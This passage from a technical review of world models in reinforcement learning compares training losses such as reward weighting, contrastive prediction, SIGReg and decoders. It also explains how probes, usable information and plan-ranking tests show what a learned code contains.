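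Ma and colleagues raised the reward weight $w_r$ in DreamerV2 from 1 to 10 and 100, and the agent learned three robot manipulation tasks much faster. They then trained agents on a fixed set of recordings of a robot pulling a lever. With the default weight, the world model predicted that the lever would move with the arm when the arm had not lifted it, and it predicted the wrong rewards. In the example they show, a weight of 100 eliminated these errors. The larger weight seems to have improved the code itself, not only the reward predictions, because networks trained to recover the true state from the code also made smaller errors.

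Their method, HarmonyDream, sets the weights automatically. Each loss $L_i$ gets a learned scale $\sigma_i$, and the model minimizes

$$\sum_i \Big[\frac{L_i}{\sigma_i} + \log(1+\sigma_i)\Big]$$

If the pixel loss is 100 and the reward loss is 1, the best scales reduce their contributions to 0.99 and 0.62, so neither dominates. The 1 inside the logarithm limits the weight of very small losses. A loss of 0.01, for example, gets a weight of about 9.5 instead of the 100 it would get without the 1.

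On two difficult manipulation tasks, HarmonyDream succeeded more than 75 percent of the time at pushing an object to a target and more than 90 percent of the time at assembling two parts, while DreamerV2 learned neither. HarmonyDream brought little improvement on the standard control tasks or on Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft. Ma and colleagues say that the images in these tasks are clean and the important objects are prominent. This pattern fits the explanation that pixel errors had kept DreamerV2 from learning small but important facts.

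Removing the pixel loss altogether ($w_o = 0$) made DreamerV2 perform worse and vary more between runs. TD-MPC, the predecessor of TD-MPC2, also has no pixel loss, and it learned more slowly than HarmonyDream on three manipulation tasks, although the two agents differ in more than their training losses.

### Predicting features of the future

Future observations provide a training signal at every step without a reward, and a model can learn from them without drawing them. Li (2026), in *Contrastive World Models*, replaces Dreamer's decoder with a matching task. From its current state $s_t$ and the actions that follow, the model has to pick out a patch of the frame $h$ steps later from among patches of other frames. The loss for one patch is

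$$-\log\frac{\exp f(s_t, a_{t:t+h}, e_{t+h})}{\sum_b \exp f(s_t, a_{t:t+h}, e_b)}$$

where $e$ stands for the encoder's features of a patch, $f$ is a learned score, and the sum runs over the candidates. The reward loss and the KL term remain.

This loss trains the encoder to keep facts that distinguish the true future from the alternatives. Choosing among 256 candidates takes at most 8 bits, and once the model chooses correctly with near certainty, encoding more detail barely lowers the loss. What the encoder keeps therefore depends on the candidates. If the light is red in all of them, encoding its color doesn't help.

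Li compared the contrastive agent with the original Dreamer on three simulated control tasks, with three training runs each. The two did about equally well on plain backgrounds, but the contrastive agent did much better on all three tasks when natural video played behind the robot. A third agent predicted features from a slowly updated copy of its encoder, with no candidates to choose among. It did about as well as the others on plain backgrounds but barely improved with training when Li added bouncing colored balls.

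Li suggests that the third agent could achieve a low loss by encoding the motion of the balls, whereas matching individual patches favors facts that predict many parts of the image. This is plausible, but a background video also helps distinguish one future frame from another. The contrastive loss does not rule out a code filled with background, and three tasks are too few to show how often that happens.

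**Predicting the next code.** LeWorldModel, one of the three world models tested in the section on sequences, predicts the next code instead of matching candidates. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, train the encoder and predictor together on

$$\|\hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1}\|^2 + 0.1\,\mathrm{SIGReg}(Z)$$

An encoder could make its codes perfectly predictable by giving every input the same code. SIGReg guards against this by projecting a batch of codes onto 1,024 random directions and measuring how far the distribution along each direction is from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Identical codes have no spread in any direction, so they are very far from that curve.

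A VAE's KL term also compares codes with a bell curve, but separately for each observation, so a code that ignores the observation can bring it to zero. SIGReg compares only the pooled codes. In the earlier identity for the rate, this means SIGReg penalizes the mismatch between the pooled codes and the prior, but not the mutual information between code and observation.

The encoder therefore has to make its 192 numbers vary, and training to reduce prediction error favors variation that can be predicted from earlier codes and actions. The encoder may drop facts that never change in the training data. When Maes and colleagues suddenly moved objects to random places, the prediction error jumped in all three environments they tested, but changing an object's color caused a smaller rise that was not statistically significant. Color normally stays fixed during an episode, so the code may record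 little about it.

**Recovering the action.** Other models guard against collapse by training the codes so that the agent's action can be recovered from them. *Delta-JEPA* (2026) trains a network to recover the action from the change between two codes. Without this loss, the model nearly collapsed on Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. *Representation World Model* (2026) uses neither next-code prediction nor a separate guard against collapse. Every version that included its main action loss succeeded on about 95 to 96 percent of Push-T trials.

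These scores are consistent with the earlier proof that an encoder trained to identify actions can leave out facts a controller needs. In Push-T the agent moves both the pusher and the block, so their positions help reveal its actions. A task with a traffic light that changes regardless of the agent's actions would be a harder test.

Predicting the future can also help when the code comes from an ordinary VAE. *PLaW-VLA* (2026) trains a robot policy to follow written instructions and also to predict future VAE codes. Removing the prediction loss lowered success from 97.4 to 96.3 percent in one set of tests and from 72.7 to 67.6 percent in a harder one. The choice to predict the future is therefore partly separate from the choice of encoder.

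### Using a robot's own sensors

A robot usually knows the angles of its joints and the position of its gripper without looking. Fu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Parsimonious Latents*, use these readings to shape the code. Their model, TC-WM, combines the readings with features from the frozen DINOv2 encoder and compresses them into a short code with a linear map. It minimizes

$$\|\hat z_{t+1}-z_{t+1}\|^2 + \|\hat p_{t+1}-p_{t+1}\|^2 + \lambda_a L_{\text{align}} + \lambda_r\|\hat u_t-u_t\|^2$$

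where $p$ stands for the sensor readings and $u$ for the features before compression. The alignment loss $L_{\text{align}}$ is contrastive and requires part of the code to identify the sensor readings from the same moment. The last term keeps the rest of the code close to what DINOv2 provides, so the code can lose pixel detail but should keep the general content of the scene.

Fu and colleagues removed these losses in turn on a task where a robot lifts an object. Without the feature reconstruction, the code collapsed, and the success rate and the quality of the decoded images fell sharply. Without the sensor losses, the robot succeeded less often even though the images stayed about as good, so image quality alone would not have revealed the problem.

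The sensor readings describe the robot, not the object it has to lift, so the alignment loss alone can't ensure that the code contains information about the object. That information has to come from the visual features or from the object's effect on later codes. The method also needs sensor readings during training, which ordinary videos don't have.

### Does a decoder help?

The results of experiments that add or remove a decoder seem to conflict, partly because a decoder both keeps the code from collapsing and makes it retain visual detail. Removing the decoder can be disastrous if nothing else prevents collapse.

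*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis et al., 2025) tests versions of DreamerV3 on 14 tasks. One version stops the reward and value predictions from training the code, and another stops the reconstruction loss from doing so. The paper concludes that the agent depends mostly on reconstruction. But blocking reconstruction left the code with little to learn from except rewards and the KL term, which is smallest when the frame adds nothing to the memory. The experiment shows that rewards were a poor substitute for pixels. It doesn't test whether another general signal could replace pixels.

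Hauri and Zenke (2026) ran that test on Crafter in *Dreamer-CDP*. They removed DreamerV3's decoder and trained the memory to predict the encoder's features for the next frame, taken before the random draw that produces the code. The Crafter score gives extra weight to rare achievements, and the ± figures for the new agent show the spread over seven runs.

| What trains the code, besides the KL term | Crafter score |
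|---|---|
| Pixels and rewards (DreamerV3) | 14.5 ± 1.6% |
| Future features and rewards | 16.2 ± 2.1% |
| Future features only | 12.7 ± 1.6% |
| Rewards only | 3.2 ± 1.2% |

Replacing the decoder did no harm, but removing it without a replacement ruined the agent's performance. The new agent wasn't clearly better than DreamerV3, whose total reward, taken from earlier publications, was higher (11.7 compared with 9.8).

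Maes and colleagues tested the opposite change by adding a reconstruction loss to LeWorldModel, which already uses SIGReg to prevent collapse. Success on Push-T fell from 96.0 ± 2.8 to 86.0 ± 7.5 percent. They suggest that next-code prediction already captures the information needed for planning, and that reconstruction makes the code store irrelevant visual detail.

The evidence for harm is fairly weak. Each score averages three training runs on the same 50 test cases, so the gap amounts to five cases and is about twice its standard error. Other small changes had similar effects. For example, raising the predictor's dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered success to 85.3 percent. Settings that suit the model without a decoder may also need to change when one is added. Push-T has a plain background, so the model has little irrelevant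 detail to store. The result does show that this task doesn't require a reconstruction loss.

A robot study found the reverse. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models*, start with a pretrained robot policy and keep it frozen. A small second policy learns to correct its actions by practicing inside a world model similar to LeWorldModel. Their method, LS-MBPO, trains that world model on

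$$L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda_{\text{reg}}\,\mathrm{SIGReg} + \lambda_{\text{img}} L_{\text{img}}$$

where $L_{\text{img}}$ is the error of images decoded from the predicted codes. On LIBERO Long, a set of lengthy manipulation tasks, the corrections raised success from 52.0 to 71.2 percent. The improvement was smaller when Tang and colleagues removed the image loss. (They report that version's score only in a bar chart.)

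They argue that the two results are compatible because planning and policy learning need different codes. They suggest that planning benefits from a compact code without unnecessary detail, while a policy that has to choose actions and estimate values can use richer information. This makes some sense, because LeWorldModel's planner looks for actions that bring the predicted code close to the code of a goal image. It weights every number in the code equally, so irrelevant detail can distort the distance, whereas a trained policy can learn to ignore that detail.

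But their experiment doesn't test the explanation, because they used neither version of their model for planning. LIBERO and Push-T also differ in many ways besides how the agent uses the code. LIBERO's scenes contain more objects, and the robot has several cameras. The image loss applies to codes predicted many steps ahead, so it also trains the dynamics. A small network provides the reward by classifying whether the robot has succeeded, based on the predicted code. If the code lacks visual detail, the policy may perform worse because it receives wrong rewards, even if it could have acted well from that code.

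Hauri and Zenke's agent learns its policy entirely from imagined sequences, as does the R2-Dreamer agent, which did well with tiny objects. Both results count against a general rule that policy learning needs a decoder. Testing Tang and colleagues' explanation would require training a world model with and without the image loss on the same task, then using each version for both planning and policy learning.

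### When the next task has a different reward

The main objection to training a code for one reward is that the next task may have a different reward. An encoder trained for driving to one destination can discard the street signs needed to reach another. *Learning Commute-Time-Preserving World Models for Planning* (2026) contrasts this inflexibility with latent learning, in which animals learn the structure of their surroundings without a reward and use it later. It argues for world models that don't depend on a task.

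One response is to combine rewards with a more general training signal, as HarmonyDream does. In the Crafter experiments, predicting future features put most of the necessary information into the code, and adding rewards brought a smaller improvement. Ma and colleagues point out that this agrees with earlier work on MuZero, which learned more efficiently when it also received a training signal from its observations. A general signal also helps when rewards are sparse, because the encoder can learn from it before the agent has earned any reward.

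Another response is to train without rewards. LeWorldModel trains only on recorded observations and actions, and a single trained model can then plan toward many different goal images. This transfer is limited, since the goals in Push-T differ only in where the pusher and the block are. If the code records little about color, as the test with color changes suggests, the model may fail on a task that requires sorting blocks by color.

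Most of the experiments in this section train and score an agent on the same task, so they don't show how much a reward-trained code loses when the reward changes. A direct test would train an encoder for one reward, freeze it, and then train a policy for a second reward that depends on something the first did not. The closest experiment in this report is Rakelly and colleagues' falling-fruit game, where even codes trained without rewards could lack information the agents needed.

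## Reading the task state out of a frozen code

When a robot fails to pick up a cube, the encoder may have left the cube out of the code, the dynamics model may predict its motion badly, or the policy may never have learned to grasp it. We can't tell which from the robot's score alone. Testing the code by itself can help narrow down the cause if we know the true state behind each frame, as we do in a simulator.

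### Probes and their controls

The usual test trains probes on the frozen code. A careful version has six steps:

1. List the variables the task depends on, such as an object's position or a light's color.
2. Freeze the encoder, and give the probe whatever the downstream system receives, whether samples or means.
3. Split the data by episode. Neighboring frames are almost identical, so a random split lets the probe succeed on test frames by remembering their neighbors.
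4. Train a linear probe and a nonlinear probe for each variable.
5. Train the same probes on shuffled labels, to find the score a probe gets when code and label have no real connection.
6. Train a strong probe on the raw observation, to check that the frame shows the variable at all.

| Linear probe on code | Nonlinear probe on code | Probe on frame | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | The code contains the fact in a simple form |
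| Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | The code contains the fact, but a linear controller can't read it |
| Fails | Fails | Succeeds | The encoder removed the fact, or scrambled it too much for these probes |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | The frame doesn't show the fact, or all the probes are too weak |

If a probe predicts the task state on new episodes and the shuffled-label control does not, the code contains that information. If the probe fails, this shows only that this probe, with this much data, could not recover it.

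*Delta-JEPA* reports probes of several world models, with 20,000 observations per task. On a two-jointed arm, a linear probe recovered the fingertip's position from the codes of one model, Sub-JEPA, with a correlation of 0.63, while a nonlinear probe reached 0.995. The codes therefore contained the position, but a weighted sum of their values could not recover it accurately.

On a task where a robot arm moves a cube to a target position, both probes failed to recover the cube's rotation from Delta-JEPA's codes, with correlations of 0.24 and 0.23. A nonlinear probe recovered it from the codes of another model, PLDM, with a correlation of 0.90, so the frames do show the rotation. The loss seems to have been harmless, since the task depends only on the cube's position and Delta-JEPA succeeded in 79 percent of trials, compared with 57 percent for PLDM. A test that checks the codes for the variables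 the task depends on avoids counting such a loss as a defect.

The cause is less clear when no probe can recover the variable. In *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (2026), linear and nonlinear probes both scored zero for the mass, drag and stiffness of objects in a model trained on vision alone. Probes scored up to 0.50 for stiffness in models also trained on touch, so they could detect stiffness when it was encoded. The images may barely show stiffness, or the vision-only model may have discarded what they show. Training a probe on the raw video could help separate these explanations.

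Too little data can also make a probe fail. *PhyLatent* (2026) tested linear probes on the codes of LeWorldModel. For the same code, the $R^2$ (1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the average) was 0.27 when the probe trained on 1 percent of the available data (fewer than a hundred frames) and 0.74 when it trained on all of it. Another warning sign of a problem with the probe is a nonlinear probe that does worse than a linear one, because it could have learned the same linear rule.

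Shuffled labels can also show how much a probe can memorize. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to read a word's part of speech from a language model's internal codes. As a control, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random but fixed label. A nonlinear probe was 97.3 percent accurate on the real labels and 92.8 percent on the random ones. A linear probe did about as well on the real labels (97.2 percent) but much worse on the random ones (71.2 percent). Shrinking the nonlinear probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered its accuracy on the random labels to about 81 percent but hardly changed its accuracy on the real ones.

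A high score from a large probe is therefore weak evidence that the encoder has organized its code around the variable. It is still good evidence that the code retained the information, because the probe could look up a word's label only if the code identified the word. Random labels can also be used to check the data split for video. If each episode is given a random label and a probe can predict that label on test frames, frames from the same episode are on both sides of the split.

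### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give an exact definition of what a probe measures. Let $\mathcal V$ be the set of prediction rules that a reader can use, such as all linear classifiers. The usable information that a code $Z$ carries about a fact $S$ is

$$I_{\mathcal V}(Z \to S) = \min_{f \in \mathcal V}\mathbb{E}\big[-\log f(S)\big] - \min_{f \in \mathcal V}\mathbb{E}\big[-\log f(S \mid Z)\big]$$

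The first term is the lowest average loss that a rule in $\mathcal V$ can reach without the code, and the second is the lowest with the code. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible rule, the difference is the ordinary mutual information. For linear regression with squared error, the difference is $R^2$ times the variable's variance.

Suppose a code has two numbers, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the traffic light is red when they match and green when they differ. The code determines the color, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But neither number alone helps predict the color, and logistic regression, the standard linear classifier, can't lower its average loss by taking a weighted sum of the two. The usable information is 0 bits for this classifier and 1 bit for a small network with a hidden layer.

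If a later layer multiplies the two numbers, their product gives the color, and the linear classifier can use the full bit. Processing can therefore create usable information, although the data-processing inequality prevents it from adding mutual information. Xu and colleagues compare this to decryption. An encrypted message carries as much information about an opponent's plans as the plain text, but a reader without unlimited computing power can use almost none of it.

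The definition also explains why a probe's success is stronger evidence than its failure. A trained probe is one rule in $\mathcal V$ and may not be the best, so apart from sampling error, the estimate from its loss on new data can only understate the usable information. When a fact has a few possible values and the probe can output any fixed set of probabilities, usable information can't exceed mutual information. For example, if a probe names the traffic light's color correctly nine times in ten, the code carries at least the 0.53 bits calculated earlier. A probe that does no better than chance doesn't put an upper limit on the information in the code, because a better rule may exist.

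### Probing world models of Breakout and Pong

In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) trained linear and nonlinear probes on every layer of IRIS and DIAMOND, the two Atari world models compared earlier. Zhang used 10,000 frames each from Breakout and Pong and read the true positions from the console's memory. The table gives the $R^2$ for Breakout at the best layer.

| Input to the probe | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle |
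|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS, linear probe | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 |
| IRIS, nonlinear probe | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.999 |
| DIAMOND, linear probe | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, nonlinear probe | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.999 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 |
| Random model | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 |
| Shuffled labels | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.53 |

Most of the information about the ball in IRIS comes from its encoder, where the linear score for the horizontal position was already 0.83. In Pong, which has no bricks, the scores for the ball were at least 0.97 for both models. Zhang concludes that both models represent the game state in an approximately linear form.

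Both models clearly encode the paddle, but the ball's height in Breakout is less certain. An $R^2$ of 0.58 means the probe's typical error is about 65 percent of the error from always guessing the average height. The encoder may have lost some of the ball's position, or the probes may have been too weak to find it.

The raw-pixel control can't settle this question, because its probe failed on the ball even though the ball is visible on the screen. The negative scores suggest that the probes were overfitting, because with shuffled labels a probe that learned nothing would score about 0, not −0.5. Some of the positive scores may be too high, because Zhang used five-fold cross-validation and doesn't mention keeping each episode within a single fold.

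DIAMOND's layers also create usable information as they process their input. Linear probes for the ball's position scored as low as −1.45 in the encoder's early layers but 0.78 in its deepest layer. The deepest layer computes its output from the earlier ones, so they must have contained the ball's position in a form that the linear probes could not read. In one later layer, the linear probe scored −0.27 and the nonlinear one 0.91.

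Zhang then tested whether IRIS uses what the probes found, by shifting its internal state along each probe's direction and measuring how much the predicted tokens changed. Larger shifts produced larger changes, with correlations of at least 0.96. But a large enough shift in almost any direction might also change the predictions, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. A more informative result is that shifts along the paddle's direction changed the predictions about 16 times as much as shifts along the ball's.

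### Searching for states with the same code

A probe can do well on average even if the code merges a few important pairs of states. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider point out that good decoding doesn't guarantee that different states get different codes. A researcher can test for this aliasing more directly by finding the nearest code from another episode for each frame and comparing the two true states. If the codes are nearly identical but the light is red in one frame and green in the other, the pair is a specific case where the system can't choose correctly. For a VAE that supplies samples, "nearly identical" means close compared with the encoder's noise.

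Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on LeWorldModel in *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*. In their task, the agent moves a red ball to a target while avoiding a white ball that bounces around by itself. They sampled 2,000 observations, paired them, and correlated the distance between the two codes with the distance between each ball's positions in the two observations. The correlation was 0.40 for the white ball and about zero for the red one. The codes varied widely, so they had not collapsed, but they seemed not to represent the ball that the agent controls.

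The planner succeeded in about 1 percent of trials. When Zhu and colleagues also trained the encoder to provide the balls' positions, the correlation for the red ball rose to 0.43 and the success rate to 92 percent.

A low correlation doesn't always mean that the fact is missing. The fact may affect only a small part of the code, and differences in everything else can then dominate the distance. On two standard tasks, the ordinary LeWorldModel had correlations of 0.01 and 0.02 but succeeded in 85 and 66 percent of trials. By contrast, the search for nearest codes can fail to show that a fact is missing. If two frames have different backgrounds, their codes may be far apart even though neither contains the light's color, so the search misses the aliasing.

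### Changing one thing at a time

The solution is to construct the pairs. The researcher renders a scene twice, moving one object or changing one light and leaving everything else fixed, and then encodes both versions. If the encoder gives the two versions means $\mu$ and $\mu'$ and the same spreads $\sigma_i$, the shift in units of the noise's standard deviation is

$$d = \sqrt{\sum_i \frac{(\mu_i - \mu'_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2}}$$

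Suppose both versions are equally likely, and a system receives one sampled code. Its best guess is the version whose mean is closer in these units. The guess is wrong only if the noise moves the sample more than halfway toward the other mean, so the guess is right with probability $\Phi(d/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

If the edit shifts the code by 0.3 standard deviations, this probability is $\Phi(0.15)$, or 56 percent, barely better than chance. At 1 standard deviation it is 69 percent, and at 3 it is $\Phi(1.5)$, or 93 percent. The sum covers every number in the code, so a shift of 0.3 standard deviations in each of 100 numbers also gives $d = 3$.

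A small shift is stronger evidence of loss than a failed probe, because the calculation gives the best possible accuracy for any reader, even one given everything else about the scene. At $d = 0.3$, no network can exceed 56 percent from one sample of that scene. A large shift is less conclusive, because a real system isn't given the rest of the scene and may fail to distinguish the light's effect from a cloud's.

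A system with memory can do better if the scene stays still, because it can average samples over time. Averaging 100 independent samples reduces the noise tenfold, so a shift of 0.3 noise standard deviations becomes a shift of 3, and the best possible accuracy rises from 56 to 93 percent. Averaging doesn't help detect a light that flashes for only one frame.

The calculation does not apply if the downstream system reads the encoder's mean, which has no noise. The system can then, in principle, detect even a tiny shift by amplifying it. In practice, detection depends on how large the shift is compared with rounding error and with shifts caused by other changes in the scene. A probe trained on the means of many different scenes tests this better than the noise ratio does. The same encoder can therefore fail the edit test for an agent that receives samples and still work for one that receives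 means.

Pasting an object crudely into an image may shift the code because the image looks unfamiliar, so it is better to change the object in the simulator and render the scene again. The researcher should also repeat the edit in many scenes, since an encoder might register a light against a dark sky but not against a bright one.

### Training a decoder afterwards

Models such as LeWorldModel have no decoder, but a researcher can train one on the frozen codes and inspect the images it produces. Caselli, Massafra and colleagues did this in *Mind the Gap* (2026) after building a hierarchical version of LeWorldModel. They kept the original model frozen and added a second predictor that predicts intermediate goals several steps ahead. The new system often planned worse than the original, so they checked whether its codes had lost information about the scene.

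Caselli and colleagues' decoder turned a single code of 192 numbers into a 224 × 224 image of the block-pushing task Push-T. They trained it first on codes of real future frames, and then also on the new predictor's codes for those frames. On validation images, reconstructions from the real codes scored 36.9 decibels and those from predicted codes 33.1. Their structural similarity scores, where 1 means identical, were 0.991 and 0.983. Caselli and colleagues conclude that the planning failures probably did not come from a complete loss of visual information.

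The score of 36.9 decibels supports this conclusion for large objects. It means an average squared error of about 0.0002, for pixel values from 0 to 1. Over the whole image, this equals the error from turning about ten pixels from black to white. If the code had lost the block's position, the error would be much larger, but leaving out an object of three by three pixels would not exceed this error.

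The score for predicted codes is harder to interpret because the decoder was trained on them with the true frames as targets, so it could learn to correct their systematic errors. A planner that compares codes directly doesn't get that correction.

Decoders can also draw things that the code doesn't contain. Push-T's background never changes, so a decoder can learn it and reproduce it from any code. If the code omits a traffic light's color, a decoder trained for realism may guess it, while one trained on squared error tends to draw a red-green mixture, which at least reveals the uncertainty. Since a picture can be convincing even when the code lacks the fact in question, the researcher has to check that fact in the decoded picture against the true frame, case by case, including cases where it has an unusual value.

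### Recovering the action

Another test, used in the earlier comparison of robot encoders, trains a network to identify the agent's action from the codes before and after it. This needs no state labels, because the recordings already include the actions. But as shown earlier, a code can pass the test while omitting facts that the agent's actions don't affect.

The test can also succeed for the wrong reason. If the recordings come from a driver who brakes at red lights, a network can predict the braking from the first code alone, without information about how the car moved. Recordings of random actions avoid this problem. The accuracy of a baseline network that receives only the first code shows how large the problem is.

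*Delta-JEPA* describes a similar shortcut for encoders that learn from this task, so it gives its network only the difference between the two codes. The paper also uses these differences to test frozen encoders. In a simple navigation task, a linear probe recovered the agent's position from a single LeWorldModel code with a correlation of 0.95. The correlation fell to 0.77 when the probe predicted the change in position from the change in code. The agent moves only a short distance in each step compared with the size of the room, so a small error in position can hide much of the movement.

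### Rare states and correlated variables

An average score can hide errors in the states that matter most. If a warning light is on in one frame out of 100, a probe that always predicts "off" is 99 percent accurate. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider mapped their prediction errors across CartPole's states and found that the errors grew at high speeds, where the system changes fastest.

A test set may also contain no examples of a rare state. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves that an event with a probability of at most $1/N$ has at least a one-in-four chance of being absent from $N$ independent samples. If a light is on in one of every 1,000 frames on average, a test set of 1,000 independent frames has about a 37 percent chance of never showing it. Researchers using a simulator can fix this by creating the rare state deliberately and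 reporting its results separately.

Correlated variables cause the opposite error, in which a probe seems to find a fact that the code lacks. Cars are usually stopped at red lights, so a probe could predict the light's color from a code that contains only the car's speed. The probe would fail in the case that matters, when a car approaches a red light at full speed. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses a conditional form of usable information, which measures how much the code helps to predict one variable when another is already known. To apply it here, the researcher trains one probe on the speed alone and another on the speed and the code together, then takes the difference between their scores as the code's contribution.

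A stricter shuffled-label control serves the same purpose. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which of a language model's internal states would work when copied into another run. Earlier states worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early a state was. The control therefore shuffled labels only among states at the same position. All 50 main probes still scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.28 for one language model and 0.26 for another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the traffic light, the equivalent control shuffles the colors only among frames where the car has the same speed.

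### Why not estimate mutual information directly?

Estimating the mutual information between state and code could replace choosing a probe, but McAllester and Stratos prove that no method can guarantee a large value from a realistic amount of data without assumptions about the distribution. If a method's lower bound is valid 99 percent of the time for every possible distribution, the bound it gives from $N$ samples will almost always be at most $2 \ln N + 5$ nats. With 10,000 samples, the limit is about 34 bits. Confirming that a DreamerV3 code carries its full 160 bits would take about $10^{23}$ samples.

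This limit does not matter for a single light, which involves at most one bit, but practical estimators have other weaknesses. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of estimator on synthetic data and real images with known mutual information. Each kind beat all the others under some conditions, so a researcher who doesn't know the true value can't easily tell which estimate to trust.

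Even an exact value of mutual information could mislead. If the encoder's mean changes smoothly with an object's position and has no noise, the mutual information between them is infinite, however small the change. Usable information is easier to estimate because it counts only what a limited set of rules can extract. For linear probes with bounded inputs and weights, Xu and colleagues prove that the estimation error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of samples.

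## When the state can be read out but planning still fails

Suppose a robot has to push a block onto a target. The goal image shows the block on the target and the arm off to one side. The code has two numbers, the arm's position and a tenth of the block's position, both in centimeters. A linear probe recovers both positions exactly. The table shows where three plans would leave the block and the arm.

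| Plan | Block's distance from the target | Arm's distance from its place in the goal image | Distance between final code and goal code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 cm | 6 cm | 6.00 |
| B | 4 cm | 3 cm | 3.03 |
| C | 8 cm | 1 cm | 1.28 |

Only the block matters, so plan A is the best and plan C the worst. A planner that ranks plans by how close their final codes are to the goal code puts them in the reverse order, even if it predicts every code perfectly.

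If the first number were ten times the block's position, the distances would be 11.7, 40.1 and 80.0, which is the right order. A dynamics model rescaled to match would predict just as accurately, so accurate prediction doesn't guarantee useful distances. Sommer and Schilling (2026) prove this more generally in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*. Unless the codes of two goals lie on one line through the current code, there are two equally exact world models that differ on which goal is closer.

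### Testing whether a code ranks plans correctly

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, name the missing property decision-metric alignment. A code has it if, for every pair of candidate plans $i$ and $j$,

$$c_{\text{code}}(i) < c_{\text{code}}(j) \iff c_{\text{real}}(i) < c_{\text{real}}(j)$$

Here $c_{\text{code}}$ is the distance from a plan's predicted final code to the goal code, and $c_{\text{real}}$ is the distance from the state the plan actually reaches to the goal state.

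They studied LeWorldModel, which plans with the cross-entropy method. The planner draws 300 random action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest code distance, draws new sequences similar to those, and repeats. Only the order of the distances affects which sequences the planner keeps, so both their tests use a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists have the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

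The main test, Plan-Real Spearman, runs 64 random plans for each of 30 start-goal pairs in both the world model and the simulator, then averages the 30 rank correlations between code distance and real cost. The other test, CEM-stage Spearman, makes the same comparison at the beginning, middle and end of the planner's search, since a code may separate good plans from bad ones but fail to rank the good ones.

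Wang and colleagues compared five ways of training the encoder on Push-T, the block-pushing task. One adds the action-recovery loss described earlier. DA-LeWM adds this loss and a second loss for predicting a demonstrator's next action from the current code and the goal code. Another variant also predicts rewards and values, but its targets used the wrong state variables. The planner never uses these extra predictions, so they can affect planning only by changing the code and its dynamics.

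| Training | State probe, $R^2$ | Plan-Real Spearman | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 0.90 | 0.280 | 49.3% |
| With action recovery | 0.89 | 0.420 | 64.0% |
| With all four extra losses | 0.89 | 0.410 | 71.3% |
| DA-LeWM | 0.90 | 0.412 | 92.7% |
| LeWorldModel without SIGReg | −6.14 | 0.031 | 2.0% |

The last encoder collapsed. Among the other four, the $R^2$ of linear probes for the state, the action and the demonstrator's action differed by at most 0.03, while success ranged from 49.3 to 92.7 percent. A reader would not have been able to tell from these probe scores which encoder was best for planning.

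The rank correlation distinguishes LeWorldModel from the three variants with extra losses, but not those three from one another. Action recovery alone gave a slightly higher correlation than DA-LeWM but a success rate almost 29 points lower.

The definition of real cost may be one reason. Wang and colleagues used the unweighted distance over seven numbers: the positions of the pusher and the block, the block's angle, and the pusher's velocity. Success doesn't depend on velocity, but it requires the block's angle to be within 20 degrees of the goal. That is only 0.35 radians, while the positions may be off by up to 20 units. A code could therefore rank rotations much better and hardly change the correlation.

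Late in the search, the correlation was close to zero for every variant. For DA-LeWM, it fell from 0.54 among the first random plans to −0.01 among the final 30. Some decline is expected because the remaining plans have similar real costs. But the near-zero correlation means the extra losses improved the coarse ordering of plans and not the choice among the best ones.

The size of the difference in success is also uncertain. Each variant had only one training run, with one pass through the data. After ten passes, DA-LeWM reached 98.7 percent, only 2.7 points above LeWorldModel's published score. Success also depended on the weight given to predicting the demonstrator's action, and was 63.3 percent at a weight of 0.03 instead of 0.1. *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (2026) provides some independent evidence that action recovery helps. Adding it to a similar model raised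 Push-T success from 72.2 to 87.5 percent with the same kind of code distance.

### When the order is guaranteed

Wang and colleagues also give a condition under which the planner is certain to rank two plans correctly. It rests on two assumptions about the states that the plans reach:

- The distance between a state's code and the goal code is between $m$ and $L$ times the real distance.
- The predicted final code is within $e$ of the code that the encoder would give the state actually reached.

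Together they imply

$$m\,c_{\text{real}} - e \;\le\; c_{\text{code}} \;\le\; L\,c_{\text{real}} + e$$

Plan $i$ is certain to rank ahead of plan $j$ if the highest possible code distance for $i$ is below the lowest possible one for $j$, which means

$$m\,c_{\text{real}}(j) > L\,c_{\text{real}}(i) + 2e$$

Suppose the encoder stretches distances by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2, and the prediction error is at most 0.1. A plan that ends at a real distance of 1 from the goal can have a code distance as high as 1.3, while one that ends at 1.6 can have a code distance as low as 1.18, so the planner may prefer the worse plan. The planner is certain to rank the first plan ahead of the second only if the second ends at a real distance of more than $(1.2 + 0.2)/0.8 = 1.75$.

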